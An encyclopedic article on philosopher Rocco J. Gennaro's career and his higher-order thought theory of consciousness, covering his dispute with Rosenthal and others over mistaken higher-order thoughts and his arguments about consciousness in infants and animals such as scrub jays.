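# Rocco J. Gennaro: career and work on higher-order thought and consciousness

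## Education, university posts and the route to consciousness research

Rocco J. Gennaro is an American philosopher of mind and a professor at the University of Southern Indiana in Evansville. Since his 1991 doctoral dissertation, he has defended the view that a mental state, such as a pain or a perception, is conscious when the person in that state also has a suitable thought about being in it. Philosophers call this the higher-order thought (HOT) theory. Gennaro developed his own version, mainly in books published in 1996 and 2012, and has also edited anthologies and written textbooks.

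### The theory in outline

Suppose someone working on a hot afternoon wants a cold drink. The desire is a first-order state, like seeing a tree, because it is about something in the world. The worker may not notice the desire for some minutes, and then becomes aware of it. Higher-order thought (HOT) theorists explain the difference by a second mental state, a thought about the first. In a 2015 interview with Richard Bright, *Higher-Order Thoughts and The Consciousness Paradox*, Gennaro gave the general form of this thought as "I am in M now", where M is the first state. A desire with no such thought directed at it is unconscious. The awareness must also be non-inferential, so a worker who merely concluded from three trips to the fridge that he must be thirsty would not yet have a conscious desire, on this theory.

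HOT theory uses "conscious" to describe single mental states. People also call a whole creature conscious when it is awake, but the theory doesn't concern that sense. A mental state is conscious in the theory's sense when there is something it is like to be in it. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and many writers now gloss it as "phenomenal consciousness". Gennaro writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* that the question for any theory is what makes a mental state conscious.

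HOT theorists start from the Transitivity Principle, which says that a conscious state is one whose subject is in some way aware of being in it. In *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg base it on the everyday observation that we are not aware of being in mental states that are not conscious, such as subliminal perceptions. This observation shows only that the states we are aware of are conscious. The principle also requires the converse, that we are aware of all our conscious states. Gennaro supports this by appealing to intuition, since being in a conscious state while totally unaware of it seems to him very odd, and perhaps a contradiction. Fred Dretske and other philosophers who explain consciousness by first-order states alone deny that we must be aware of our conscious states.

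The principle also doesn't specify what kind of awareness is involved. David Armstrong and William Lycan took it to be a sort of inner sense, resembling perception, though Lycan has since changed his mind. Gennaro and David Rosenthal, the best-known HOT theorist, take it to be a thought. Rosenthal set out the view in a 1986 paper, "Two Concepts of Consciousness", and Gennaro's *Consciousness and Self-Consciousness* (1996) follows his lead, according to its publisher.

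HOT theorists answer the regress objection by holding that the higher-order thought about the desire is normally unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further conscious thought directed at it, and so on without end. The thirsty worker normally attends to the drink, not to the desire for it. The higher-order thought becomes conscious only in introspection, when the worker attends to the desire itself. It is then conscious because a third, unconscious thought is directed at it.

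The line between conscious and unconscious is less clear in practice than in the example of the thirsty worker. Bright asked about a driver who follows a familiar road by habit. Gennaro answered that the driver still sees the road consciously, but with little attention. He said that the visual field does not go dark, and suggested that we would crash if we didn't see the road consciously. This last point seems hasty, since HOT theory allows unconscious perceptions and nothing in it stops them from guiding behaviour.

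### Degrees and posts

Gennaro grew up in New York City and took a BA in philosophy and religion at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, in 1985. He then earned an MA (1989) and a PhD (1991) at Syracuse University. Gennaro's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists his first posts after the doctorate as visiting and adjunct assistant professorships at Le Moyne College, also in Syracuse, from 1991 to 1995.

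In the fall of 1995 he became an assistant professor at Indiana State University in Terre Haute, which promoted him to associate professor in 2000 and to full professor in 2005. He served as interim chair of philosophy there from 2006 to 2008. Two courses he developed, Philosophy of Psychology and Minds, Machines, and Cognition, were close to his research, but much of his teaching was not, including Ethics and the Good Life, which he taught twenty times.

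He moved to the University of Southern Indiana in 2009 as professor and department chair, and chaired the department until the summer of 2018. During those years he also directed a new minor in cognitive science and was interim chair of the psychology department for part of 2016. The university's profile page, *Rocco Gennaro*, lists his current post as Professor of Philosophy, and its faculty page, *Dr. Rocco J. Gennaro*, places the post in the Political Science, Public Administration and Philosophy Department.

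### The dissertation and the first papers

Gennaro does not seem to have explained in print why he began studying consciousness. When Bright asked about his background, he named his universities, posts and interests but gave no reason for choosing the subject. His work shows how he came to it, starting from a question about the self.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick directed Gennaro's dissertation, *Does Consciousness Entail Self-Consciousness?* (1991), in which Gennaro answered yes. He noted that philosophers generally say no because some primitive forms of consciousness do not seem to need self-consciousness, and because self-consciousness looks like a sophisticated capacity that could easily be missing while someone tastes soup or feels an itch.

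His main argument relies on higher-order thought (HOT) theory. In his view, what best explains why some mental states are conscious is that the person also has an accompanying thought about being in them. He argued that the accompanying state must be a thought, and that reductionist accounts do not give the explanation needed. Having thoughts about one's own mental states is already a modest form of self-consciousness, so anyone with conscious states is self-conscious. Such self-consciousness does not require introspection, which is a more sophisticated form of self-awareness.

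A second group of arguments concerned whole creatures. Gennaro first argued that having a mind does not by itself require consciousness. For each of several capacities that a conscious creature might need, he then tried to show that being conscious involves the capacity and that the capacity involves self-consciousness. One argument concerned phenomenal states, the states that there is something it is like to be in. Another concerned *de se* attitudes, which are attitudes about oneself as oneself. (A shopper who sees his own torn coat in a mirror, but takes the reflection for a stranger, has a belief about himself but not a *de se* one.) A third concerned episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. He judged that most, but not all, of these arguments succeed. The 1996 book has chapters on all three topics.

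How much the main argument proves depends on what "self-consciousness" means. A critic could say that Gennaro defines it so weakly that the entailment is almost trivial. If a thought about one's own state counts as self-consciousness, and HOT theory puts such a thought behind every conscious state, then the conclusion follows at once and the argument depends entirely on HOT theory. Gennaro (2002), in *Jean-Paul Sartre and the HOT Theory of Consciousness*, gave two replies to the objection about the definition. The first is that few philosophers since Hume have thought we are ever conscious of an unchanging self, so the term's ordinary meaning is fairly open and leaves some room to stipulate. The second is that other philosophers have proposed weaker definitions, including Van Gulick, Gennaro's supervisor, for whom merely having information about one's own mental states is enough. Gennaro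 thinks that is too weak, so the two already disagreed on this point well before Van Gulick published criticism of Gennaro's 2012 book. These replies defend the definition, but the conclusion still depends just as much on HOT theory.

The argument from memory was the first to appear in a journal. In a December 1992 article in *Philosophical Psychology*, Gennaro argued that consciousness requires episodic memory and that episodic memory requires self-consciousness. He wanted to revive a thesis of Kant's and connect it with psychological research on amnesia. Kant had argued that a subject can experience an ordered world only by holding successive perceptions together as its own, which might involve some memory of its own past. The argument matters for Gennaro's case because it does not start from HOT theory. Its first step, that consciousness requires episodic memory, is the harder one to accept,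 because people with severe amnesia lose much of their episodic memory and still see, hear and feel pain. A defender has to say that some minimal form of episodic memory survives in them.

A second article, from April 1993, named HOT theory in its title and replied to the British philosopher Peter Carruthers, who had published "Brute Experience" (meaning the experience of non-human animals) in 1989. Carruthers also explains consciousness by higher-order thought, and accepts that most animals therefore lack consciousness. Gennaro later cited Carruthers's paper as an example of wrongly supposing that the higher-order thought must itself be conscious, the assumption that leads to the regress. This matters for animals because thinking consciously about one's own experiences is much more demanding than having an unconscious thought about them.

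### Leibniz and Sartre

Gennaro has also looked for higher-order thought (HOT) theory, or something near it, in earlier philosophers. His first such study grew out of a summer seminar on Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz that he attended at Syracuse in 1995. Jonathan Bennett, a historian of philosophy, led the seminar with money from the National Endowment for the Humanities. It also led to many of the essays in *New Essays on the Rationalists* (1999), which Gennaro edited with Charles Huenemann for Oxford University Press. Contributors included Bennett, Edwin Curley and Margaret Wilson.

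Nadler (2000), in *New Essays on the Rationalists (review)*, found the essays consistently high in quality, but thought most of them focused too narrowly on very small problems. He also complained that no contributor asked whether "rationalist" is a useful label. He saw hardly any issue on which the three philosophers agree and all the so-called empiricists dissent.

Gennaro's own chapter was *Leibniz on Consciousness and Self-Consciousness*. Leibniz is a promising candidate for a HOT theorist because he believed in unconscious perceptions. This was unusual. As Rosenthal and Weisberg point out, theorists before the late nineteenth century tended to treat mental states as automatically conscious, so they had no need to explain what makes some states conscious and others not. For Leibniz, a perception becomes conscious when "apperception" accompanies it. Gennaro reads apperception as a higher-order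 thought, and reflection as a more sophisticated kind of apperception. This distinction lets Leibniz say that animals apperceive, although most of them cannot reflect or reason.

Other scholars reject the reading of Leibniz as a higher-order theorist. Larry Jorgensen objects that it violates Leibniz's principle of continuity, that nature makes no leaps. A higher-order thought is either present or absent, so consciousness would seem to switch on all at once. Barth also argues against this reading in *Leibniz on Phenomenal Consciousness*. The continuity objection looks serious as a point about Leibniz, but it doesn't count against HOT theory, which doesn't include that principle.

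In his 2002 paper on Sartre, Gennaro followed Kathleen Wider, who had already related Sartre to recent analytic philosophy of mind. He began from a belief he shares with Sartre, that all consciousness is self-consciousness. Sartre distinguished "positional" consciousness, which is directed at an object, from the "non-positional" consciousness that accompanies it. A reader absorbed in a novel is positionally conscious of the story and non-positionally conscious of reading. When the reader stops to think about the reading, this reflection is a new act of consciousness that has the first as its object.

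These levels fit HOT theory well. The absorbed reader's background awareness corresponds to the unconscious higher-order thought, and reflection corresponds to introspection. Sartre also saw the regress, and denied that a conscious state needs an act of reflection to be conscious of itself. He wrote of the non-positional awareness that "it is one with the consciousness of which it is consciousness". Gennaro concludes that Sartre's view is closer to his own version of HOT theory, in which the higher-order thought is part of the conscious state, than to Rosenthal's, in which the two are separate.

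Sartre rejected the Freudian unconscious, but higher-order thought (HOT) theory depends on unconscious mental states. Gennaro responded by separating the question of whether all mental states are conscious from the question of whether all conscious states are self-conscious. Sartre seems to answer yes to both, while Gennaro answers no to the first and yes to the second. The answer to the first question does not determine the answer to the second. Gennaro also collected passages in which Sartre appears to waver, including one about a pain that a reader forgets while absorbed in a book and later finds to have been there all along. He conceded, however, that Sartre's position cannot be made entirely consistent with HOT theory's reliance on unconscious mental states.

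Gennaro argued that the background awareness is either conscious, which starts the regress, or an unconscious mental state. In 2002 he therefore held that we "must" interpret Sartre as logically committed to unconscious higher-order thoughts. By Gennaro (2015), *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance*, he held only that we "could" interpret Sartre's view that way, or reasonably modify it. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because Sartre said that consciousness of self "is not dual", and a reader who takes him at his word will not grant that the awareness is a second state, conscious or unconscious. Some philosophers similarly call the awareness "acquaintance", a direct relation that represents nothing. Gennaro replies that if there is any relation here, even one between two parts of a single state, it is best to treat it as one part representing the other.

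## Gennaro's theory and the dispute over mistaken higher-order thoughts

Gennaro's first book, *Consciousness and Self-Consciousness*, came out in March 1996, five years after his dissertation, and defended the same conclusion, that consciousness entails self-consciousness. He subtitled it a defence of HOT theory, but disagreed with Rosenthal on one point that became central to his later work. For Rosenthal, the HOT is a separate state from the perception it makes conscious. Gennaro drew the boundary of the conscious state widely enough to include the HOT, making the thought intrinsic to that state, and called this the "wide intrinsicality view".

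The view seems to date from the 1996 book. Gennaro traced it back that far in his 2015 chapter on acquaintance, and Picciuto, a philosopher with a rival theory, also cites the book in a list of views on which conscious states represent themselves. Gennaro defended the view more fully in a 2006 paper and then in 2012.

In the second book, *The consciousness paradox*, Gennaro (2012) gave one chapter to the wide intrinsicality view and another to arguing against its closest rival, self-representationalism. His larger aim was to show that seven theses about consciousness, including claims about infants and animals, are consistent with one another. He also defended conceptualism, the view that the subject's own concepts structure all conscious experience. This commits him to saying that the concepts in a higher-order thought determine what an experience is like, which critics have used against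 him.

### Seeing a brown tree

Suppose a picture of a brown tree flashes on a screen too briefly for a viewer to notice it. Her visual system registers the tree, so she has a first-order state that represents it. But she has no thought about being in that state, and her perception is unconscious.

If the picture stays on the screen, she sees the tree consciously. On Gennaro's account, she now has a thought directed at her perception, such as "I am seeing a brown tree now". The perception and the thought are parts of one complex state, which is the conscious state. The thought is unconscious because her attention is on the tree. In a 2022 article, Gennaro defined a mental state M as conscious if and only if its subject has a suitable unconscious thought, M*, directed at M, and both M and M* are proper parts of a complex conscious state.

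In introspection she turns her attention from the tree to her seeing of it. M* is now conscious, because a further unconscious thought, M**, is directed at it. In this case Gennaro agrees with Rosenthal that the conscious thought is entirely distinct from the perception it is about.

In both conscious seeing and introspection, the highest thought is unconscious, so the regress stops as it does for Rosenthal. But in Gennaro's version, a conscious state has an unconscious part. Uriah Kriegel, the main defender of self-representationalism, has argued that this is a contradiction. Woolley's *A Critical Assessment of the Higher Order Thought Theory of Consciousness* (2014) gives Gennaro's answer, that the objection commits the fallacy of division by assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. A choir can be loud while one of its singers is silent. This answer removes the contradiction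 but doesn't explain how two unconscious parts make a conscious whole, and two other critics, Adams and Shreve, pressed Gennaro on this. In *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory* he quotes them asking how something non-conscious can "bestow" consciousness on something else that also lacks it. His answer depends on what concepts do, and comes up again with the hard problem below.

Another objection is that people sometimes perceive consciously without the required thought. *Reply to Gennaro* gives the example of change blindness, in which someone looks at two pictures in turn and misses a difference between them, even one as large as a missing engine on a Boeing 747. The viewer consciously sees the engine but has no thought that she is experiencing the difference. This objection looks weak, because HOT theory requires her to have a thought about seeing the engine, and she can have that thought without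 realising that the engine changed.

### Where Gennaro parts from Rosenthal and Kriegel

Rosenthal keeps the HOT separate mainly because he wants consciousness to be explainable. He defines an intrinsic property as one that a thing has without being related to anything else. He argues that if consciousness were intrinsic, it would be simple and unanalysable, and we could make no progress in understanding it. Gennaro calls this a false dilemma, because a complex state can have an internal structure that we can analyse. He seems to be right, since chemists analyse the internal structure of molecules.

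Gennaro's positive reasons are less persuasive. He says that consciousness does not seem to be a relational property like "being to the left of". Rosenthal can reply that consciousness may not be as it seems from the inside. Gennaro also thinks neuroscientists are more likely to locate what makes a brain state conscious inside that state, but as Woolley points out, this assumes what Gennaro needs to show. According to Woolley, Rosenthal regards the whole difference as terminological. That would be a fair description if the two theories differed only over where to draw the boundary of a state.

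Kriegel's theory is closer to Gennaro's. Kriegel at first seemed to hold that a conscious state literally represents itself, so that M and M* are identical. Gennaro objects that M* cannot then explain what makes M conscious, since it is M. In a 2009 book, Kriegel moved to the view that one part of the state represents another, which is nearly Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view. But unlike Gennaro, he thinks our awareness of our own experience is itself conscious, though only peripherally, like our awareness of things at the edge of the visual field.

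The strongest point in Kriegel's favor is that not all consciousness is attentive. People who concentrate on a film are still dimly conscious of the seats around them, so they might be dimly conscious of their own watching too. Gennaro (2007), in *Representationalism, peripheral awareness, and the transparency of experience*, distinguished four theses about peripheral awareness and accepted three. He rejected the one that self-representationalists need, that peripheral awareness of our own experience accompanies our focal awareness of the world. He reports finding no such awareness when absorbed in a film or in building a bookcase. He suggests that others may think they find it because we often shift quickly between attending to the world and introspecting.

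It is hard to see how introspection could settle this, because anyone who checks for the awareness is already introspecting. Gennaro has one advantage that doesn't depend on introspection. If the awareness is itself conscious, Kriegel must explain what makes it conscious, which risks restarting the regress.

### When the thought is wrong

Suppose someone looks at a green leaf and has a first-order state that represents green, but because of a misfiring in the brain, the accompanying HOT is "I am seeing red". If the person experiences green, the HOT seems to play no part in determining what the experience is like, and if the person experiences red, the perception seems to play no part. Joseph Levine gave a well-known version of this example in 2001, in which the object is a red diskette case and the HOT is of green.

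Rosenthal answers that the experience is of red. On his view, what an experience is like consists in how the subject's mental life appears to the subject, and the HOT determines this. Richard Brown, who reviewed Gennaro's 2012 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that year and sides with Rosenthal, adds that the first-order state would still make the person behave as though seeing green. Rosenthal also holds that when a HOT is "empty", with no first-order state to be about, the subject still has the experience that the HOT describes.

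Rosenthal's everyday example of an empty HOT is dental fear. A frightened patient feels pain when the dentist touches a part of the mouth that an anaesthetic has numbed. Rosenthal argues that the patient has no first-order state of pain, only a HOT of being in pain, and yet the pain is real to the patient. The example is not decisive, because the anaesthetic blocks only the nerves in the mouth. Fear might still produce a first-order state of pain in the brain, and the HOT would then be about that state.

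Ned Block argued in 2011 that empty HOTs make the theory incoherent. According to Block, HOT theorists hold both that a suitable HOT is sufficient for a conscious state and that a state must be the object of a HOT to be conscious. An empty HOT meets the first condition but not the second. Weisberg (2011) replied that HOT theory explains the sense of "what it's like" that matters, and that the incoherence comes from Block's own assumptions. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, also held that the objection from misrepresentation cannot succeed.

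Gennaro thinks the objection succeeds against Rosenthal's answer. HOT theorists set out to explain consciousness by a relation between two unconscious states, and if the HOT alone is enough, they have given up that explanation. The lower state was also supposed to be the one that becomes conscious. Rosenthal says that HOTs have no felt qualities, so Gennaro asks how a HOT alone could give anyone an experience of red.

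Gennaro himself holds that the person with a perception of green and a HOT of red has no conscious experience of either colour, because the complex state exists only if its parts match. In the 2012 book, as Woolley quotes it, he says that if only some of the concepts fail to match, only "that aspect of the conscious state would not exist". The person might still see the shape of the leaf. In his 2015 chapter, Gennaro compares the diskette case to achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision that follows some brain injuries.

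### Brown's objections

Brown traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in the Transitivity Principle, which says that we are aware of being in our conscious states. Gennaro reads it relationally, to mean that the subject is aware of an existing first-order state. On the non-relational reading, which Brown prefers, the subject is aware of *itself as* being in a state, and people can be aware of themselves as being in states they are not in. Gennaro therefore wants to explain how a particular state becomes conscious, while Brown and Rosenthal want to explain how a person's mental life appears to them.

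Brown then turns to a premise in Gennaro's argument for conceptualism, that the content of a HOT determines how the subject experiences something, "provided that there is a match with the lower-order state". Brown asks why this condition is not ad hoc. A person with a perception of green and a HOT of red has everything the theory requires: a first-order state, a HOT and a relation between them. If the HOT determines the experience when it is accurate, it should also do so when it is mistaken. Gennaro justifies the condition on the grounds that the red that would have been conscious is missing. Brown replies that this is a reason only for someone who already accepts the relational reading.

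Brown could have gone further, because even the relational reading does not obviously require accuracy. Someone who mistakes a coat on a chair for a dog still sees the coat. Similarly, someone who mistakes a perception of green for a perception of red still seems to be aware of the perception of green, so the Transitivity Principle would count it as conscious. The relational reading explains why an empty HOT produces no conscious state, since there is no state for the subject to be aware of, but it doesn't explain why a mistaken HOT produces none.

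Brown also argues that the matching condition fits badly with Gennaro's account of introspection. Suppose that someone has the correct HOT "I am seeing red", but a third-order thought misrepresents this HOT as being about seeing green. According to Brown, Gennaro expects the person to seem to be seeing green, because the third-order thought determines how things appear. Yet under the matching condition, a mistaken HOT about a first-order state would produce no appearance at all.

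Gennaro defends his view in the 2015 chapter by arguing that introspection leaves a "gap" for error, because the introspecting thought is separate from its target. A person can therefore consciously think "I am angry" when the underlying state is jealousy. An ordinary conscious state, which is directed at the world, has no such gap. This explains the jealous person's mistake well enough, but in Brown's example the mistake lies between the third-order thought and the second-order one. On the wide intrinsicality view, these are parts of one complex state, just as the perception and the HOT are in ordinary seeing, so the matching condition should apply to them too. Gennaro could accept this and say that no conscious introspection occurs in Brown's example, but he would then have to withdraw what Brown reports him as saying about introspection.

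Brown later defended the non-relational reading more generally. In *Conceptualizing Consciousness*, Berger and Brown argue that three recent objections to HOT theory fail for the same reason. They note that many theorists assume that consciousness is a feature of actually existing mental states. Gennaro shares this assumption.

### The rock and the hard problem

Thinking about a rock does not make it conscious, and Alvin Goldman asked in 1993 why thinking about a mental state should. In *The HOT theory of consciousness*, Gennaro (2005) paired this "problem of the rock" with David Chalmers's "hard problem", which is to explain how or why brain activity produces subjective experience. He argued that these objections, which suggest that HOT theory proves too much and too little respectively, are two aspects of the same problem.

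Gennaro answers the rock problem by saying that a HOT theorist must find something special in both the thought and its object. The object must be a mental state, which for Gennaro means that it plays a certain causal role in the organism or is a certain kind of brain process. On the wide intrinsicality view, it must also be able to combine with the HOT into one complex state. Woolley takes this to mean that even a rock lodged in someone's head would not qualify, because it contains no concepts for the HOT to match.

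Brown objects that Gennaro has explained why rocks are excluded, but not why being the object of a thought makes a mental state conscious. Brown thinks the non-relational reading avoids the problem, since nobody can be aware of themselves as being in a rock, and the HOT does not confer a new property on anything. Woolley, who otherwise defends Rosenthal, thinks Rosenthal's similar answer comes closer to blocking the question than to answering it. That seems fair, but Gennaro is the one who needs an answer, because he holds that a first-order state changes from unconscious to conscious.

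Gennaro's answer relies on concepts. He borrows Kant's distinction between sensibility, through which we receive information, and understanding, which applies concepts to it. Some sensory information reaches the level of unconscious mental states, which become conscious only when the subject applies concepts to them in a HOT. Someone looking at a brown tree experiences it as a brown tree partly because her HOT contains the concepts "brown" and "tree". An example from Rosenthal, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this some support. People who take a wine-tasting course acquire concepts such as "dry" and "heavy", and the wine then tastes different to them. But such cases show at most that new concepts alter experiences people already have, and they don't solve the hard problem of why there is any experience at all.

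Gennaro says that why applying concepts should produce consciousness is "not a legitimate question", and that the explanation stops there. Brown objects that this explanation does not favour the relational view. If the concepts in the HOT produce the experience, they should produce it even when the HOT is mistaken. And if there is no experience of red because the first-order red is missing, then the first-order state must contribute the colour, and Gennaro has to explain why it can't do so without a HOT. Brown's own answer is that only the concepts in a HOT make people aware of themselves as being in a state, and that consciousness just is this appearance of being in a state. A defender of the hard problem would ask why the appearance has to feel like anything, so Brown's explanation, like Gennaro's, stops earlier than a sceptic would want.

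Chalmers criticised attempts to reduce consciousness directly to brain activity. In a separate reply to him, Gennaro argues that HOT theorists first explain consciousness in terms of unconscious mental states and turn to the brain only in a second step. This may avoid Chalmers's original criticism, but the same question arises about the unconscious mental states.

### The replies of 2013 and 2015

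The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium on *The Consciousness Paradox* in 2013, with commentaries by Josh Weisberg, Robert Van Gulick and William Seager and a reply by Gennaro. Before writing his commentary, "A Problem of Intimacy", Weisberg had already challenged theories that make the awareness of a state part of that state. *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy* explains that defenders of these theories often claim to handle empty higher-order thoughts better than Rosenthal does, because the representing part and the represented part belong to the same state. Weisberg also agrees with Rosenthal that explaining how things seem to the subject leaves nothing else to explain.

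In his encyclopedia article, Gennaro cites the 2013 reply to support his position that a conscious experience requires at least a partial match of concepts. He objects that on Weisberg and Rosenthal's view, the HOT alone accounts for the conscious experience. This is a fair objection to a theory that began from a relation between two states. It answers Weisberg's challenge about empty HOTs but gives no independent reason for requiring a match when both states exist.

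On Van Gulick's alternative, the theory of "higher-order global states", a first-order state becomes conscious when a larger state recruits it, and the subject's self-awareness is implicit in the larger state. This also puts the awareness inside the conscious state, arguably without a distinct thought that could be mistaken. Gennaro has a reason to keep the thought, since thoughts contain concepts and on his view concepts shape experience. He also defended this link between HOT theory and conceptualism in the 2013 reply. That reason counts against Van Gulick only if one accepts conceptualism.

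David Pereplyotchik, writing in *Philosophical Psychology* in 2015, accused Gennaro of an "intrinsic-ergo-accurate fallacy", the inference that a HOT must be accurate because it is part of the state it represents. A thought can be part of a state and still misrepresent it. Woolley makes the same point with the sentence "this sentence consists of four words", which misstates its own length. Gennaro had answered in the book that sentences and pictures lack the psychological integration of conscious states, which is true but does not show that integration rules out error.

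Gennaro (2015), in *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs*, denied ever making the inference. He wrote that a HOT can misrepresent its target, but that the two cannot then produce a conscious experience that reflects incompatible concepts, such as red and green applied to the whole of one object. He also complained that Pereplyotchik had ignored the final version of his principle. That version allows a partial match, more specific concepts in one state than in the other, or several concepts in the HOT that combine to match one in the first-order state.

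These qualifications allow Gennaro to describe some real disorders. People with associative agnosia can see an object without recognising it. Gennaro suggests that when such a patient looks at a whistle, the first-order state may register a whistle while the HOT contains only concepts such as "silver", "roundish" and "object". The match is partial, and the patient consciously sees a silver, roundish thing that has lost its meaning. This description is plausible, but Rosenthal could also accept it, since on his view a HOT with only those concepts would produce the same experience. Agnosia therefore gives no reason to prefer the matching condition. Woolley adds that the qualified condition may be too loose. If a first-order state contains only the concepts "object" and "colour", then "strawberry" and "red" match it, but so do "banana" and "yellow". Gennaro would need to say that the perception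 of a strawberry already contains something more specific.

In his 2015 reply, Gennaro meets Pereplyotchik's charge by no longer requiring HOTs to be accurate, only accurate enough whenever a conscious state results. But Brown called this condition ad hoc, and Gennaro still gives no reason for it. He also does not discuss dental fear, which Pereplyotchik had used in Rosenthal's favour. He ends by claiming that the wide intrinsicality view is superior to Rosenthal's theory, "or at least just as plausible".

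## Animals, infants and the brain: the evidence for and against

Gennaro built his 2012 book around seven theses. He thinks each is plausible on its own, but together they look inconsistent. In plain words, they are:

1. Some version of HOT theory is true.
2. The hard problem of how brain activity produces experience has a solution.
3. The subject's own concepts structure all conscious experience (conceptualism).
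4. We acquire most of our concepts, but a small core is innate.
5. Infants have conscious mental states.
6. Most animals have them too.
7. There is a plausible account of how the brain realises HOTs, and it can guide research in neuroscience.

The thought "I am in pain now" contains a concept of oneself and a concept of pain. A newborn baby or a squirrel may have neither, so the first thesis seems to rule out the fifth and sixth. Learning is also hard to explain. Children seem to get the concept of a tree from seeing trees, but if nobody can consciously see anything without applying concepts to it, an infant with too few concepts could never start learning. Brown, in the review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees with Gennaro that the seven theses are consistent, but thinks that anyone who wants to hold all of them should adopt Rosenthal's version of HOT theory.

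### The concepts infants start with

Gennaro's answer to the problem about learning is that infants are born with enough concepts to have coherent experience right away. As Brown's review lists them, the innate concepts include:

- object and substance
- space, motion, shape and distance
- time and persistence
- cause
- number
- self
- a few others, such as negation, affirmation and existence

Children acquire the rest through causal contact with the world. On Gennaro's account, a child has the concept of a tree when she has a mental representation that trees cause more effectively than other things do. A shrub may sometimes trigger it, but it is still the concept of a tree as long as trees have triggered it more often.

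This list includes a concept of self but no concept of seeing, wanting or being in pain, and a HOT also requires a concept of that kind. Gennaro's account of learning suggests a way to fill this gap without circularity. HOT theory allows unconscious pains, and these could cause an infant to form the concept of pain. But the infant would then feel no conscious pain until it had formed the concept, so the fifth thesis would be false of the youngest infants. Gennaro could avoid this by adding some mental-state concepts to the innate stock, though that would make the stock less modest.

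He also argues that the concepts in a HOT can be very simple. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that self-consciousness requires the ability to think of oneself as oneself in the first person, which she tied to language. In *Cotard syndrome, self-awareness, and I-concepts*, Gennaro (2020) questions whether having a concept of oneself requires complete mastery of it. He thinks such concepts come in degrees, and the simplest only distinguishes one's own body from other things. Many animals plausibly have this simplest concept. This makes it easier to attribute the "I" in "I am in M" to a squirrel, but it doesn't make the concept of the mental state M any less demanding.

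### Carruthers and the monkey's tomato

Peter Carruthers, whose early paper on animals Gennaro answered in 1993, accepts the conclusion that Gennaro wants to avoid. In his version of higher-order theory, a perception is conscious when it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about it, even if no such thought occurs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his reasons is that a separate HOT for every experience would take up an unbelievable amount of space in the brain. Unlike Gennaro's theory, his doesn't require an actual HOT for each conscious experience, but the animal must still be capable of higher-order thought.

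Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, doubts that many animals are conscious. Researchers still dispute whether chimpanzees can think about mental states, and if they cannot, he thinks probably no animals except humans have phenomenal consciousness. He relies on experiments by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees begged for food from an experimenter with a bucket over her head as readily as from one who could see them. Carruthers says he would happily accept that chimpanzees or dolphins are conscious if they turned out to have higher-order thoughts.

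Most people find it obvious that dogs and cats have conscious experiences. Carruthers explains this as an illusion of the imagination. When we wonder what an animal's perception is like, we imagine it from the inside, and so we give it the features of our own conscious experience. Robert Lurz objects that we have a better reason for believing this. We explain a shopper's choice of a ripe tomato by her conscious experience of red, so we should explain a monkey's choice of a ripe fruit in the same way. Carruthers replies that the shopper chooses the tomato because she sees that it is red and believes that red tomatoes are ripe. In his view, she would have made the same choice even if her experience had not been conscious.

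Carruthers supports this reply with research by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who proposed that humans have two visual systems. One produces unconscious outputs that guide fine hand movements, such as reaching for a cup, although most people would assume that conscious sight guides their fingers. The other produces conscious outputs that support planning and beliefs. All mammals seem to have both systems, and Carruthers thinks humans may differ in this respect only by also having a faculty of higher-order thought. He also argues that animals without phenomenal consciousness might still deserve sympathy, so the question matters less than people suppose.

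Gennaro's belief in animal consciousness does not depend on HOT theory. In *Consciousness* (2018), an encyclopedia article on animals, he looks for four kinds of evidence: communication, learning and problem-solving, similarity to the human brain, and behaviour such as flinching. Chickens with crippling injuries, for example, choose feed that contains a painkiller far more often than feed without it. But Carruthers could give the same explanation as for the tomato, that unconscious pains guide the chickens' choices. To answer him within HOT theory, Gennaro needs evidence of behaviour that animals could not produce without thoughts about their own minds.

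Gennaro first rejects the assumption behind the chimpanzee experiments, that an animal that can think about its own mental states should also be able to think about others' mental states. He adds that some animals can probably do both. Laurie Santos and colleagues let rhesus monkeys steal grapes from a human competitor who was looking away. The monkeys reliably chose a silent container over a noisy one, apparently because they understood that the person would hear the noise. They may instead have learned that noise brings trouble, although they preferred silence only when it helped them avoid detection.

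### What the scrub jays remember

Gennaro's best-known example is memory in scrub jays, birds that hide food and come back for it later. In an experiment published in 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let each jay hide wax worms in one half of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other half, with 120 hours between the two sessions. The jay could search the tray four hours after the second session, so it had hidden the worms either 4 or 124 hours earlier. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but one group had learned in earlier trials that worms rot. Before the test searches, the experimenters removed the food and changed the sand so the birds could not rely on sight or smell.

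Three of the eight birds in this group did not store both foods during the tests. Of the other five, four looked first on the worm side after 4 hours, and all five looked first on the peanut side after 124 hours. To check whether the jays had simply forgotten worms faster than peanuts, the experimenters gave a second group fresh worms at every recovery during training. These birds all looked first on the worm side after both intervals. The first group had therefore kept track of what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago.

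As in his 1992 article, Gennaro links episodic memory to self-consciousness. His argument here is that someone who remembers an event recognises it as part of their own past. He infers that the jays have a self-concept that can figure in higher-order thoughts.

This inference goes well beyond the experiment. A freezer label can record what was stored, where and when without recording who stored it. A jay's memory could likewise represent worms stored on the left side long ago without representing the jay. It might not even represent a time, since the bird could treat a faint memory as a sign that the food is old. Clayton and Dickinson called the memory "episodic-like", noting that human recall comes with a conscious experience of self, which has no obvious expression in the behaviour of animals without language. Droege (2012), in *Assessing evidence for animal consciousness*, also thinks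 that the debate over the jays reveals the limits of behavioural evidence. Clayton later wrote with Jamie DuBois about what it is like to be a member of the crow family, and they describe their answer as speculative.

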